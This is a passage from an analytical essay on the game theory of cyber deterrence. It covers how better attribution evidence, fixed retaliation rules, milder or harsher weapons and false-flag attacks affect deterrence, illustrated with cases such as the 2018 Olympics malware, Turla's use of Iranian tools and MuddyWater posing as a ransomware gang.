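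If the United States punished only when it found the snippet, attacking would add 1/4 to North Korea's risk of punishment, which is less than the attack is worth. So North Korea attacks more often, until traffic without the snippet again implies a 50% chance of guilt. This happens when North Korea attacks 1/3 of the time. Out of 48 cases, the 16 attacks then produce eight such clues, and so do the 32 cases without an attack. The United States now punishes every time it finds the snippet, but only 1/3 of the time when it finds the traffic alone.

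The new evidence is more informative in Blackwell's sense, because the United States could recover the old evidence by treating the snippet as ordinary suspicious traffic. But the United States decides whether to punish after seeing the evidence, and North Korea knows that it will not ignore a missing snippet. Committing to a rule in advance could solve this problem. For every 12 opportunities, the United States suffers one more attack and gets to punish one attack with certainty. In the model, an attack always harms the defender at least as much as a correct punishment benefits it, so the snippet does not leave the United States better off. But when North Korea refrains from attacking, the snippet lowers its risk of wrongful punishment from about 17% to 8%.

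The damage also depends on how often the snippet appears. With the other numbers unchanged, the attack rate would climb towards 37.5% as the share of attacks containing the snippet approached one-third. Above one-third, attacks would stop because the snippet alone would make them unprofitable. So a partial improvement in evidence can be worse than none, even when a larger improvement of the same kind would work.

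Baliga and colleagues conclude that pursuing too much certainty is usually a mistake. A defender that is almost sure of the culprit already punishes almost every time, so a stronger clue can hardly make it punish more often, but the clue's absence can make it hesitate. "Usually" may be too strong. If North Korea attacked half the time, for gains that no penalty could outweigh, suspicious traffic would imply a 75% chance of guilt, which would fall only to 67% if the snippet were missing. The United States would punish in either case, so the snippet would do no harm.

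### Improvements that attackers don't know about

Both examples assume that attackers know what the defender can detect. If the United States kept the snippet secret, North Korea would keep attacking a quarter of the time, and American punishment would become more accurate. More informative evidence cannot hurt the defender if attack rates stay the same.

But a capability does not deter anyone while it stays secret, and using it may reveal it. In the example, the United States would stop punishing whenever the snippet was missing, so the share of attacks it punished would fall from a half to a quarter. North Korea could notice the drop. Baliga and colleagues consider it unrealistic that attackers would know nothing of such improvements. Governments also advertise their progress. In 2012, US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta publicly warned potential aggressors that the United States could locate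 them.

A defender can choose partial disclosure instead of secrecy or full disclosure. Tan (2023), in *Optimal transparency of monitoring capability*, studies an employer-like principal that privately decides whether to buy a costly monitoring capability, and an agent that then decides whether to work or shirk. Giving the agent only partial information about the purchase is more efficient overall than telling it everything. But the agent then sometimes shirks and receives the whole benefit, unless the principal also has private information about how the agent's signal is generated. Partial disclosure therefore doesn't necessarily benefit the defender.

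### What later research adds

Tan's model is an inspection game, in which an inspector tries to catch someone who may be breaking a rule. Baliga and colleagues believed they were the first to show that more informative evidence can hurt the inspector in such a game. They mention a related 1995 result by Jacques Crémer, who showed that an employer can benefit from knowing less about an employee's performance, because this makes some threats credible. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) describes a similar problem with penalties. If a monitor considers only the present and cannot commit to a policy, a higher penalty leads it to monitor less.

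*Accuracy and Preferences for Legal Error* (Mungan, Obidzinski and Oytana, 2020) instead models a court that sets its standard of proof in advance. For any given risk of convicting an innocent person, more accurate evidence allows this court to convict more of the guilty, so the greatest deterrence it can achieve goes up. However, under the standard that achieves this deterrence, the court may convict more innocent people than before.

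Even a fixed policy can undermine deterrence if its aim is accuracy. *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (Penn 2025) models an algorithm that rewards people based on a noisy score of their behaviour. People know the rule before they choose whether to comply. In one example, the most accurate rule that rewards high scores leads 81% of people to comply and classifies 78.7% correctly. A rule that rewards the lowest scores leads only 13% to comply but classifies 80.1% correctly, because it is easy to guess what people did when nearly everyone violates. An investigative agency judged only by its share of correct attributions could face a similar temptation, though it would seldom have this much control over suspects' behaviour.

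If a snippet is missing, the United States could look for other evidence, an option that the North Korean example leaves out. Chaigneau and Sahuguet analyze an analogous choice in *The Complementarity Between Signal Informativeness and Monitoring*, where a firm judges a manager by its earnings and can also monitor the manager directly. More informative earnings can make some results more ambiguous, which makes monitoring more valuable. But looking for more evidence takes time, and a delayed response has drawbacks.

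In *The Wrong Kind of Information*, Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider (2021) find that better evidence can discourage useful acts when the act itself may or may not be wrong, rather than encourage harmful ones as in the examples of Baliga and colleagues. A doctor or an official decides whether to go ahead with a risky project using some information that a court could later verify and some that it could not. If the verifiable part becomes more precise, well-meaning people become more afraid to act against it, even when everything they know taken together favours the project.

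No one seems to have documented a real forensic advance that led to more attacks. The examples of Iran's improved detection and the North Korean snippet are both hypothetical. A real case would also be hard to recognise, because better detection reveals more attacks even if the number of attacks hasn't changed. In the Iranian example, the number of attacks that Iran notices rises from 26 to 50, but it would have risen to 34 even if neither attacker had changed its behaviour.

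### Which error to reduce first

Under the basic condition for deterrence, punishing an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as failing to punish a guilty one, which suggests that it doesn't matter which error is reduced first. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) credit this result to a 1986 paper by the economist Ivan Png. Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objected that the result does not hold for mistaken identity, and *The Effect of Type-1 Error on Deterrence* argues that it generally does not hold for mistakes about the act either.

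A defender that decides case by case has another reason to care which error it reduces, because errors also affect its willingness to punish. Reducing false alarms is the safest first step because it cannot backfire as long as the defender still detects as many real attacks. If detection does not affect identification, cutting false alarms from 2% to 1% raises suspicion as much as increasing detection from 40% to 80%. This is useful for a defender that sees plenty of attacks but is too unsure to respond. If the defender misses most attacks, better detection helps more, because in this example it also adds 40 percentage points to the chance of noticing an attack.

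A shortage of investigators is another reason to reduce false alarms. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a regulator that uses AI to detect harmful conduct by a firm, which can redesign the conduct each time it is caught. Below a certain level of investment, more monitoring can add to the regulator's workload without reducing the harm. When there are too few people to review what the AI flags, the false positive rate matters as much as the detection rate.

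After reducing false alarms, the defender should next seek evidence that distinguishes between suspects who leave similar traces, especially in cases where it now punishes nobody. New sensors are riskier if the attacks they reveal are hard to attribute. Before buying them, the defender should ask whose traces the newly detected attacks will resemble, and whether it would still punish that suspect once the sensors are in use. More proof in cases that already lead to punishment should come last, unless the new clue would appear often enough to deter attacks by itself.

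Better forensic evidence does little for deterrence if the defender would not punish even a proven culprit. The Stimson Center (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that cyber deterrence depends primarily on political resolve rather than technology.

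## Fixed retaliation rules and case-by-case decisions

Even a defender with plenty of resolve, such as the one in Baliga and colleagues' model, can punish too little if it decides case by case. By the time it decides, the violation has already happened and punishment can't prevent it, so the defender weighs the benefit of hitting the culprit against the risk of hitting somebody innocent. It ignores that attackers chose whether to attack based on how often they expected it to punish. A defender that fixes a retaliation rule before any violation can take this into account.

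### What commitment adds

A defender that decides case by case punishes suspect i when its benefit from a correct punishment, y, exceeds the probability that i is innocent. Under the best rule it could commit to, it punishes i when

y > 1 − suspicion of i − deterrence bonus,

where

deterrence bonus = γ fᵢ (πᵢ − π₀) lᵢ ÷ [n π₀ + γ Σ pⱼ (πⱼ − π₀)].

The denominator is the same as in the formula for suspicion. In the numerator, πᵢ − π₀ is how much more likely the signal becomes if i attacks. The density fᵢ measures how many of i's possible gains lie at its cutoff, where a slightly greater threat would deter it. The last factor, lᵢ, is the defender's net loss from an attack by i, including any wrongful punishments that follow and minus the benefit of any correct one. If suspicion of i is 50% and the bonus is 0.2, the defender punishes under the fixed rule whenever y exceeds 0.3, rather than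 the 0.5 it would require case by case.

Baliga and colleagues prove that under the best rule, no attacker attacks more often than it would if the defender decided case by case, and in general all attackers attack less. For any given attack rates, the bonus makes the defender more willing to punish, so each attacker has more reason to refrain. Contagion then works in reverse and lowers the rates further.

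When attacks become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the signals the defender sees. Some signals then no longer justify punishment, so the defender doesn't necessarily punish more after every signal.

Commitment also weakens the contagion between attackers. Suppose A becomes more aggressive and the defender shifts its punishments from B to A. An attack by B now harms the defender more, because the defender is more likely to punish A for it by mistake and less likely to punish B. This gives a committed defender a new reason to deter B, which can offset B's greater incentive to attack when suspicion is more likely to fall on A.

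### A rule that punishes less often

An invented case from the same article shows how a rule can combine harshness with restraint. A single attacker has an opportunity to attack half the time. An attack is worth either 1/4 or 1 to it, with equal probability, and it loses 1 if punished. The defender's y is 1/5 or 3/5, also with equal probability, and the defender loses 1 if attacked. A strong signal appears after half of all attacks and in one-sixth of the periods without an attack. An ambiguous signal appears a third of the time, whether or not there was an attack. Otherwise the defender sees nothing unusual.

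The table shows what happens over 96 periods, in which the attacker has 48 opportunities.

| | Case by case | Committed to the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 48 | 24 |
| Chance of guilt after the ambiguous signal | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of guilt after the strong signal | 75% | 50% |
| Share of ambiguous signals punished | 1/2 | 0 |
| Share of strong signals punished | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Correct punishments | 20 | 9 |
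| Wrongful punishments | 12 | 9 |

If the defender decides case by case, it punishes after either signal when its y is 3/5 and never when its y is 1/5. An attack then adds only 1/6 to the attacker's risk of punishment, so the attacker strikes at every opportunity. The committed defender punishes after three-quarters of the strong signals, which raises the added risk to 1/4. This is just enough to deter the attacks worth 1/4, but nothing can deter the attacks worth 1. The committed defender never punishes after the ambiguous signal. Doing so wouldn't deter attacks, because the signal is equally likely with or without one, and now that there are fewer attacks, the chance of guilt is too low to justify punishment on other grounds.

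The article gives the attack rate as 1 without commitment and 1/4 with it, but these figures measure different things. The first is the share of opportunities that the attacker uses. The second fits only as the share of all periods in which an attack occurs, and the article's calculation of the defender's suspicions implies the same reading. (The attacker's cutoff under commitment also happens to be 1/4.) As a share of opportunities, the attack rate falls from 1 to 1/2 under commitment, so commitment halves the number of attacks rather than cutting it to a quarter.

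The rule is hard to keep. Once it has deterred half the attacks, even a strong signal means only a 50% chance of guilt. A defender whose y is 1/5 would punish willingly only if that chance were at least 80%, yet the rule requires it to punish half the time. The defender would rather make an exception, and if attackers expect exceptions, the attacks worth 1/4 resume.

The same lesson applies to real signals, which are seldom completely uninformative. Baliga and colleagues compare signals that differ only in how strongly they point to one suspect. If commitment makes the defender more willing to punish after the weaker signal, it also makes the defender more willing to punish after the stronger one. They use this result to criticise proposals for more aggression in every case. One example is Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's idea of holding governments responsible for any cyberattack launched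 from their territory, although a server's location is weak evidence of who attacked.

The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* describes an ambiguous case from 2008, when a worm gained access to American war-planning materials. Russian foreign intelligence was the main suspect, but some observers thought the worm was so unsophisticated that it might have got there without malicious intent. A 2019 slide deck from the research company NSI summarises the advice for such cases as retaliating aggressively when attribution is clear and holding back when it isn't.

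### Threaten the most deterrable suspects

The deterrence bonus is large if the evidence identifies the suspect well, or if many of the suspect's possible gains lie near its cutoff. Baliga and colleagues call such a suspect deterrable. A suspect may be deterrable because it lacks the technology to hide its traces, because nobody is trying to imitate it, because its own networks are vulnerable, or because its domestic politics make retaliation painful. The bonus does not depend directly on how often the suspect attacks.

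Suppose the defender can raise one suspect's cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6. Suspect A attacks in 60 of every 100 opportunities, but it stands to gain more than 0.6 from 59 of those attacks. Suspect B attacks in only 20 of every 100, and it stands to gain between 0.5 and 0.6 from 10 of those attacks. Directing the extra threat at A would prevent one attack, while directing it at B would prevent ten.

Baliga and colleagues object that if the Pentagon's focus on Russia and China means ranking adversaries by aggressiveness, it ignores how each would respond to a stronger threat. But their argument doesn't show that Russia and China are hard to deter. Aggressiveness is much easier to measure than deterrability, because a government can count attacks but can't easily tell how many were barely worth making to the attacker.

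### Harsher and milder weapons

A rule also has to specify the punishment. The United States has long refused to limit itself to answering cyberattacks with cyberattacks. In 2011 the Obama administration reserved the right to use all necessary means, and the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review allowed nuclear retaliation for devastating non-nuclear attacks, including cyberattacks. In 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers.

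Baliga and colleagues describe each weapon by the damage it does to the target, the benefit the defender gets from using it on a guilty party, and the cost of using it on an innocent one. After seeing the evidence, the defender picks the weapon with the largest

benefit − (1 − suspicion) × cost of error,

or does nothing if every weapon gives a negative result. They prove that adding a weapon more destructive than all the existing ones never increases attacks, but adding a milder one can.

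The following numbers show why:

| Weapon | Damage | Benefit | Cost of error | Used when all three are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | suspicion between 25% and 83% |
| Existing | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | suspicion between 83% and 90% |
| Harsh | 3 | 0.6 | 3 | suspicion above 90% |

With only the existing weapon, the defender punishes when suspicion exceeds 60%. Adding the harsh weapon changes its responses only above 90%, where the damage triples. If it adds the mild weapon instead, it also punishes at suspicions between 25% and 60%, which strengthens deterrence in that range. But between 60% and 83%, it now inflicts damage of 0.3 instead of 1. If most attacks leave evidence that puts suspicion in this higher range, the mild weapon weakens deterrence overall, and the defender would gain by renouncing it in advance.

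The US response to the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures may show how having a mild way to retaliate affects deterrence. According to Edwards and colleagues, the United States had no comparable target in North Korea. It publicly blamed the North Korean government and imposed largely symbolic sanctions. Having the option of symbolic sanctions weakened the threat of retaliation if the United States would otherwise have done something more painful, but strengthened it if the United States would have done nothing.

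The model's support for harsher weapons depends on narrow assumptions. Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the danger of making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal. The target of a punishment in the model cannot hit back, so there is no escalation. The defender's loss from a mistaken punishment is also fixed, however the victim reacts. Finally, the attackers are certain that the defender would use a weapon whenever the formula makes that the better choice. In practice, a threat of nuclear retaliation for a data theft would fail because attackers would not believe it.

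### When tolerating an attack is rational

No threat works against some attackers. Edwards and colleagues model this problem as a "Blame Game" between one attacker and one victim. After an attack, the victim either blames the attacker, possibly with a counterattack, or stays silent. Blame hurts the attacker only if the attacker is "vulnerable", for example because the victim can strike back or because exposure would embarrass it diplomatically. A victim that blames an invulnerable attacker looks powerless or provokes retaliation. Silence is risky too, because the public may demand a response.

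Some victims know whether the attacker is vulnerable. A victim that doesn't know should blame when

chance that the attacker is vulnerable > (cost of failed blame − cost of silence) ÷ (gain from successful blame + cost of failed blame).

Suppose a victim loses 60 if it blames someone and the blame fails, loses 10 if it stays silent, and gains 40 if the blame succeeds. Blaming is then better than silence only if the chance of success is more than 50%. If public outcry raises the loss from silence to 40, a chance of more than 20% is enough.

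An invulnerable attacker always attacks. A vulnerable one that expects blame attacks only if its gain exceeds the damage from blame. If the victim seems too unsure to act, the vulnerable attacker refrains only if it thinks the chance that the victim secretly knows the truth is greater than its gain divided by the damage. With a gain of 30 and a damage of 100, it refrains if it thinks this chance is above 30%.

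A victim that knows the attacker is invulnerable should tolerate the attack whenever assigning blame would do the victim more harm than staying silent. Edwards and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why Japan did not directly accuse China when China halted rare earth exports to press for the release of a detained fishing captain. After the 2016 hacking of the Democratic National Committee, by contrast, public pressure made silence damaging. The United States blamed Russia, although President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would have much effect.

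Public outcry works somewhat like a commitment, since it makes inaction more damaging for the victim. It can deter a vulnerable attacker, but if the attacker is invulnerable, it only pushes the victim into a futile response. Edwards and colleagues therefore advise a victim facing an invulnerable attacker to reduce the outcry or to limit the harm it would suffer from assigning blame. They also find that better attribution rarely helps a victim by itself. If one side is better at attribution than the other, the risk of conflict can increase, because the side that knows less is likely to be attacked and may decide to strike first. If a third party or an accident leads one side to blame the other wrongly, the accused side may find it worthwhile to attack in turn.

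The historical cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because an analyst can easily call an attacker invulnerable after seeing its victim stay silent. In the model, an attacker is also either vulnerable or not, and the victim cannot change this, whereas real governments can look for sanctions that hurt.

### Threats that cost nothing to make

An attacker may not know how hard the defender could hit back. A state can demonstrate a missile by testing it, but a cyberweapon usually exploits an unknown flaw in software, and demonstrating it would prompt others to repair the flaw. So the defender can only describe its abilities, and attackers cannot check the description.

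In *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, the working paper behind their 2022 article, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) ask whether such talk can deter anyone. In their model, a defender is either strong or weak and tells a single attacker, truthfully or not, which it is. They prove that the defender cannot always tell the truth in equilibrium, because if the attacker believed every statement, some defenders would do better by lying. There are always equilibria in which the attacker ignores the talk. Under some conditions, there is also one in which a strong defender always claims to be strong and a weak one sometimes does, so the attacker can learn something from the claim.

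In one numerical example, this lowers the attack rate from 77.2% to 71.5%. Oddly, the deterrence comes from admissions of weakness. By the paper's formulas, the attacker strikes about 41% of the time after the defender admits weakness and about 87% of the time after it claims strength. A defender that claims strength retaliates whether or not it sees signs of an attack, so the attacker gains nothing by refraining. A defender that admits weakness retaliates only when it sees them, which gives the attacker a reason to refrain.

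In another example, talk raises the attack rate from 26.0% to 72.9%, yet the defender's expected loss falls slightly, from 0.260 to 0.249, where an unpunished attack counts as a loss of 1. The defender punishes wrongly less often, and more of the attacks come when it is strong and benefits most from hitting back. Welburn and colleagues kept this result in the published article, where they describe the defender as luring the attacker. The same conditions also allow the equilibrium without informative talk, and the working paper does not explain how the players would settle on one or the other.

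### Doctrine and delegated authority

The most obvious way for a state to try to commit itself to a retaliation rule is to publish a doctrine. A bipartisan group of US senators once wrote to the president that the lack of clear consequences was an "open invitation" to attackers, and the Stimson Center also recommends that states signal more clearly. Baliga and colleagues suggest that a military doctrine can be binding if commanders who depart from it are penalized. Without some such penalty, a doctrine is a non-binding statement of the kind Welburn and colleagues study.

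The White House (2026) released a new national cyber strategy in March and said it addressed adversaries as well as Americans and their allies. TechRadar's *American power will finally stand up in cyberspace* quotes its promise not to confine responses "to the 'cyber' realm", but found it unclear whether this meant sanctions or military force. The promise declares resolve but, unlike a retaliation rule, does not specify what evidence would lead to what punishment. Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier government policy. The Pentagon has been preparing its own strategy, and officials have previewed an emphasis on offensive operations, according to DiMolfetta's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026).

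A government can also delegate the decision in advance. In 2018 the United States let the head of its Cyber Command make many decisions about cyber retaliation with little consultation. In the model, this helps if the commander is more aggressive (has a higher y) than the politicians, because a more aggressive defender deters all attackers better. But a commander who decides case by case still ignores the deterrence bonus, and may also punish more after ambiguous signals, where a good rule calls for restraint.

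Delegated authority also needs forces to carry it out. In September 2026, Katie Sutton of the Pentagon said that requests for cyber operations far exceeded what the Pentagon's forces could fulfil (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). A promise to answer every clear attack in kind would be hard to keep under those conditions.

A White House memorandum of August 2026 lets vetted American companies run cyber operations against foreign criminal groups but, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations*, not against hackers directed by states. Baldoni (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, notes that every operation needs written government approval, so the government still decides case by case. The exclusion also requires somebody to judge, before each operation, whether a criminal group works for a state. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector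 Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reports warnings about both escalation and attribution.

### How attackers could exploit a rule

Attackers in the commitment model know the rule but cannot tamper with the evidence. If they could, they could use a fixed rule to work out how to avoid punishment. In the hypothetical example above, the committed defender never punishes after the ambiguous signal, so an attacker that learned to make its attacks look ambiguous would never be punished. A defender deciding case by case would punish it at least some of the time.

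A rule is also slow to react to planted evidence. Under the rule, 12 of the 24 strong signals come from real attacks. If a rival planted the strong signal in 24 of the periods in which the suspect does nothing, the chance of guilt after a strong signal would drop to 25%. A defender that decided case by case and knew about the planting would stop punishing. A defender committed to the rule would punish 36 times, 27 of them wrongly. Worse, the strong signal would appear in half of the periods without an attack, as it does after half of all attacks. The suspect would face the same risk whether or not it attacked, so the threat would no longer deter it.

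A defender could write exceptions into the rule or keep parts of it secret, but both bring back some of the discretion that the rule was meant to remove. Attacks by autonomous AI agents may require a response within moments, so Baldoni proposes that governments set thresholds in advance at which companies may take narrow, reversible steps on systems they control, such as revoking access or isolating a machine. Entering anyone else's systems abroad would still need government approval. If planted evidence triggered the automatic steps, the defender could undo most of the harm. But these steps mainly limit the damage from an attack, and the decision to punish would remain case by case.

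## False flags and hiding behind the usual suspect

An attacker that can tamper with the evidence can make its attack look like someone else's work. Even without forging anything, it can exploit another actor's bad reputation by striking when the defender already suspects that actor, as in the contagion described earlier. If the evidence points to the attacker, it can claim it was framed. Baliga and colleagues extended their model to include planted evidence and predict whom an attacker will try to frame.

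### Choosing whom to imitate

In the extension, only one attacker, the mimic, can imitate the others. (If several could, they would tend to imitate the same victim, because each one's false clues would give the others more cover. There could then be several equilibria, depending on which victim they settled on.) The mimic decides how often to attack and how often to imitate each possible victim. When the defender detects one of the mimic's attacks, the clue points to the victim if the imitation succeeded. If it failed, the clue points at random to one of the attackers other than the victim, possibly the mimic itself.

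The defender knows the mimic exists and how it tends to behave, so even a perfect disguise leaves the mimic under some suspicion. Suppose B commits 40 violations and C commits 10, and each leaves only its own trace. The mimic commits 10 and can copy either trace perfectly. If it always copied B, it would commit 10 of the 50 violations that looked like B's, so the defender would put the chance that the mimic was responsible for each one at 20%. A violation that looked like C's would then raise no suspicion of the mimic, so the mimic would do better to copy C sometimes. Its best mix is eight imitations of B and two of C, which keeps suspicion of the mimic at about 17% after either trace.

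In general, the mimic divides its attacks so that this product is the same for every actor it imitates:

(chance that the imitation succeeds − 1/n) × (average risk − risk after a clue pointing to that actor).

Here n is the number of attackers, each risk is the mimic's chance of punishment after a particular clue, and the average covers the clues pointing to each of the n attackers. An actor that is harder to copy therefore has to offer safer cover to be worth imitating. (The article leaves out the 1/n, but its own derivative leads to this version.)

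### Why a recognisable actor makes a good disguise

Baliga and colleagues conclude that, other things being equal, the mimic prefers to imitate an actor that is aggressive, easy to detect, easy to identify and easy to copy. An aggressive actor commits many violations of its own, among which a forged one is inconspicuous. If the defender misses half of those violations, it has only half as many genuine traces to compare with the forged ones, which is why an actor that is easy to detect offers better cover. Ease of copying matters because a failed imitation may point back to the mimic. (It may also mean that the mimic needs fewer attempts, so this part of the result fits the number of clues planted better than the number of attempts.)

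The mimic should prefer to imitate an actor that is easy to identify, because more genuine clues point to that actor. This holds even though a defender that knows an actor's habits well might seem hard to fool about it. Suppose B and C each commit 20 violations. The evidence identifies B correctly 90% of the time and C only 50% of the time, and the errors fall evenly on the other two suspects, one of whom is the mimic. Then 23 genuine violations leave a clue pointing to B, and 11 leave a clue pointing to C. If the mimic adds four violations that look like B's, the chance that it committed any given violation pointing to B is 4 in 27, or 15%. If it imitates C instead, the chance for a violation pointing to C is 4 in 15, or 27%.

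The condition "other things being equal" is important here, because an actor that is easy to identify by its private tools is also hard to copy if nobody else can get them. But the tools may not stay private. Carnegie Endowment (2017) notes that a state's malware may become public once security researchers catch and analyse it, and that another state may steal it. So the most thoroughly studied hacking groups may be both easy to recognise and fairly easy to imitate.

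### The Winter Olympics, 2018

On 9 February 2018, malicious software disrupted thousands of computers supporting the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony. *The devil's in the Rich header*, an analysis by the Russian security company Kaspersky, reports that the part that erased files contained a hidden record of the programming tools used to build it. This record exactly matched one in earlier software by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group.

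Kaspersky's analysts noticed the match on 13 February but thought it too good to be true. The record listed much older tools than the ones that had produced the program, so somebody must have copied it. The analysts also found another version that had a genuine record and was apparently built less than two hours after an attack on hotels in Pyeongchang. The attackers had probably been in a hurry and forgotten to forge the record. One of the analysts, Vitaly Kamluk, told SecurityWeek that the attackers had counted on the forgery being very hard to prove.

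Others had doubts just as early. On 14 February, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) suggested that the code's similarities to that of several unrelated groups might be a false flag, but named no culprit. By 24 February, American officials had told the Washington Post that Russian spies carried out the attack and tried to make it look like North Korea's work.

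The public charges took much longer. In October 2020 the United States charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with a series of attacks that included this one (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, 2020). Britain put the probability that a GRU unit was responsible at 95% or more, and said the unit had tried to pass for Chinese as well as North Korean hackers (UK government, *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games*, 2020). Moscow has repeatedly denied such allegations, Dawn reported.

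The disguise aroused suspicion within five days and failed within about two weeks, but the formal accusation came 32 months after the attack. It was also easier to show that the evidence was forged than to find out who had forged it. Kaspersky's analysis discredited the best evidence against North Korea but did not identify another culprit.

### Turla and the Iranian tools

Turla, a hacking group that investigators suspect is based in Russia, went beyond copying traces and broke into an Iranian hacking group's systems. It took the group's tools, the keys needed to use them, and lists of the group's victims. According to NCSC's *Advisory* (2019), a report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre with American support, the Iranians almost certainly did not know. Turla tried the tools on networks it had already entered, then used them against new victims, mostly in the Middle East. NCSC's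 *UK and US intelligence exposes Turla group attack* explains that the attacks, in more than 35 countries, would have looked Iranian to the victims.

Investigators traced the attacks to Turla despite its use of Iranian tools because it mixed them with its own. Some victims had both on their networks, and some of the Iranian tools received instructions from servers that investigators already associated with Turla. The security company Symantec described one such case in June 2019, and the British and American agencies exposed the wider operation on 21 October 2019, after a two-year investigation, according to Computer Weekly.

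The NCSC linked the tools to Turla in November 2017 but mistakenly treated them as Turla's own, an error it corrected in 2019. Until then, a defender that relied on the earlier advice could also have blamed Russia for a genuine Iranian attack.

Baliga and colleagues present the operation as an attempt to hide Turla's origin. The NCSC's advisory puts more weight on the access Turla gained to Iran's victims. Turla might have wanted the tools even if they offered no disguise, so the case is weaker evidence for the mimicry model than the Olympics attack is.

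### Spies who pose as criminals

In a more recent case, from early 2026, intruders posing as the ransomware gang Chaos stole data from an organisation, demanded a ransom and published the data on the gang's website. The security company Rapid7 investigated the intrusion and, in *Muddying the Tracks* (May 2026), attributed it with moderate confidence to MuddyWater, a group that belongs to Iran's intelligence ministry.

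The intruders never encrypted the victim's files, although ransomware gangs normally encrypt files to extort money. They also told the victim to look for a ransom note that did not exist. They had signed their software with a digital certificate that researchers had already tied to MuddyWater. Rapid7 thinks the group may have adopted the Chaos name because investigators had exposed an earlier operation, in late 2025, in which it used another ransomware gang's name.

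Chaos fits the model's description of a good disguise well. It had claimed 36 victims by late March 2026 and announces its attacks under its own name, so it is aggressive and easy to detect and identify. It also recruits outside hackers to attack under its brand, which makes it easy to copy. *Iran-Linked MuddyWater Poses as Ransomware Gang to Mask Espionage* (Palmer, 2026) reports a similar warning from another security company, NCC Group, about state hackers who pose as ransomware gangs. Such a disguise is useful even if it doesn't last. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek told Cybersecurity Dive that defenders may at first treat the intrusion as ordinary crime, which can slow attribution.

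### What a disguise costs

Imitation takes no effort in the model, but Turla had to break into another intelligence operation before it could pass for Iranian. Attackers also have to keep all the evidence consistent. A forged clue on the surface can conflict with how the program was built, the servers that control it, or what the intruders do once inside. All three disguises failed because of such conflicts.

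Exposing a false flag can also add to the attacker's blame. An attacker that planted evidence can hardly claim that the damage was an accident, and the actor it framed has a grievance. The forgery may narrow the suspects to those with the skill to produce it. So far the extra blame seems to have had few consequences. Britain called the GRU's actions against the Games "cynical and reckless", but none of the American charges was for framing North Korea.

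A failed disguise can still help the attacker if it makes people doubt all attributions. Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* quotes Kamluk as saying that attribution is "getting impossible". Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, drew the opposite lesson from the Turla case and promised that British capabilities would "ultimately identify" attackers who hide, but a defender has an interest in saying this whether or not it is true.

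The known cases cannot settle the disagreement, because they come almost entirely from disguises that failed. A completely successful false flag is recorded as an ordinary attack by the actor it framed. Three exposed disguises could therefore be most of those ever attempted or a small fraction. The Carnegie Endowment says that nobody has a comprehensive picture of how common false flags are. The average time to exposure is also a poor guide to how long disguises last, because it leaves out those that have not yet failed. Successful false flags would also add to the framed actor's reputation for aggression, making that actor an even better disguise next time.

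A loose group of criminals took credit for the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, but investigators now believe Russians were behind it, according to The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026). The British government had still not named a culprit in October 2026, according to UNN's *Россию подозревают в масштабной кибератаке на Jaguar Land Rover* (2026).

### The usual suspect's alibi

The possibility of a false flag also helps the usual suspect. In the example with 40 genuine violations by B and eight imitations, a clue pointing to B implies only an 83% chance that B is guilty. Without the mimic, the same clue would be proof. A defender that needs 90% certainty stops punishing B, even for violations that B really committed. B gets the same protection if the defender merely believes that one in six of these clues is forged. In equilibrium such beliefs are correct, but real defenders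 have to guess and may protect B by overestimating how many clues are forged.

China may have benefited from the possibility that other attackers were using its computers. In 2009 researchers at the Information Warfare Monitor uncovered GhostNet, a spying operation that had entered government and commercial networks around the world from China. They considered the Chinese government a leading suspect but thought that another state might have worked from inside China, "perhaps in an effort to deliberately mislead observers". About five years earlier, investigators had traced the Titan Rain attacks on American computers to Chinese internet addresses and had similar doubts. P. W. Singer and Allan Friedman, whom Baliga and colleagues quote, write that attackers elsewhere have a reason to hijack Chinese computers, which gives Chinese attackers a ready excuse.

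Baliga and colleagues think fear of false flags was a key reason the United States seemed reluctant to retaliate in both cases. They cite no evidence that anybody framed China, so the cases illustrate an alibi rather than a known false flag. Governments also have other reasons not to punish spying, especially that they spy themselves.

B's unsupported claim that it was framed should not change the defender's mind, since B would say so whether or not it was guilty. The defender learns more if B offers to let investigators examine its servers, provided that a guilty B would be less willing to make that offer. Baliga and colleagues suggest that a defender could also gain by asking suspects about one another. A suspect will say only what minimises its own risk, but some of its answers may affect only the risk to other suspects. They leave this idea for future research.

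The defender can also give more weight to evidence that is hard to forge, and keep some of its methods secret so that a mimic doesn't know what to copy. A mimic may still forge the right clue, as the Olympics attackers did with one that Kaspersky believed nobody had used for attribution before.

*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, describes a hypothetical case in which Iranian operatives steal American fighter plans through a server in China, using North Korean coding techniques, and the United States retaliates against China. The essay recommends holding back in such ambiguous cases, which lowers the risk of punishing a framed state but also leaves the usual suspect some room to claim it was framed.

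Deterring the mimic would weaken the alibi that imitation gives B. If the threat of punishment cut the imitations of B from eight to four, there would be a 91% chance that B was guilty when a clue pointed to it, and the defender that needs 90% certainty could again punish B.

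## Why some attackers claim responsibility and others stay anonymous

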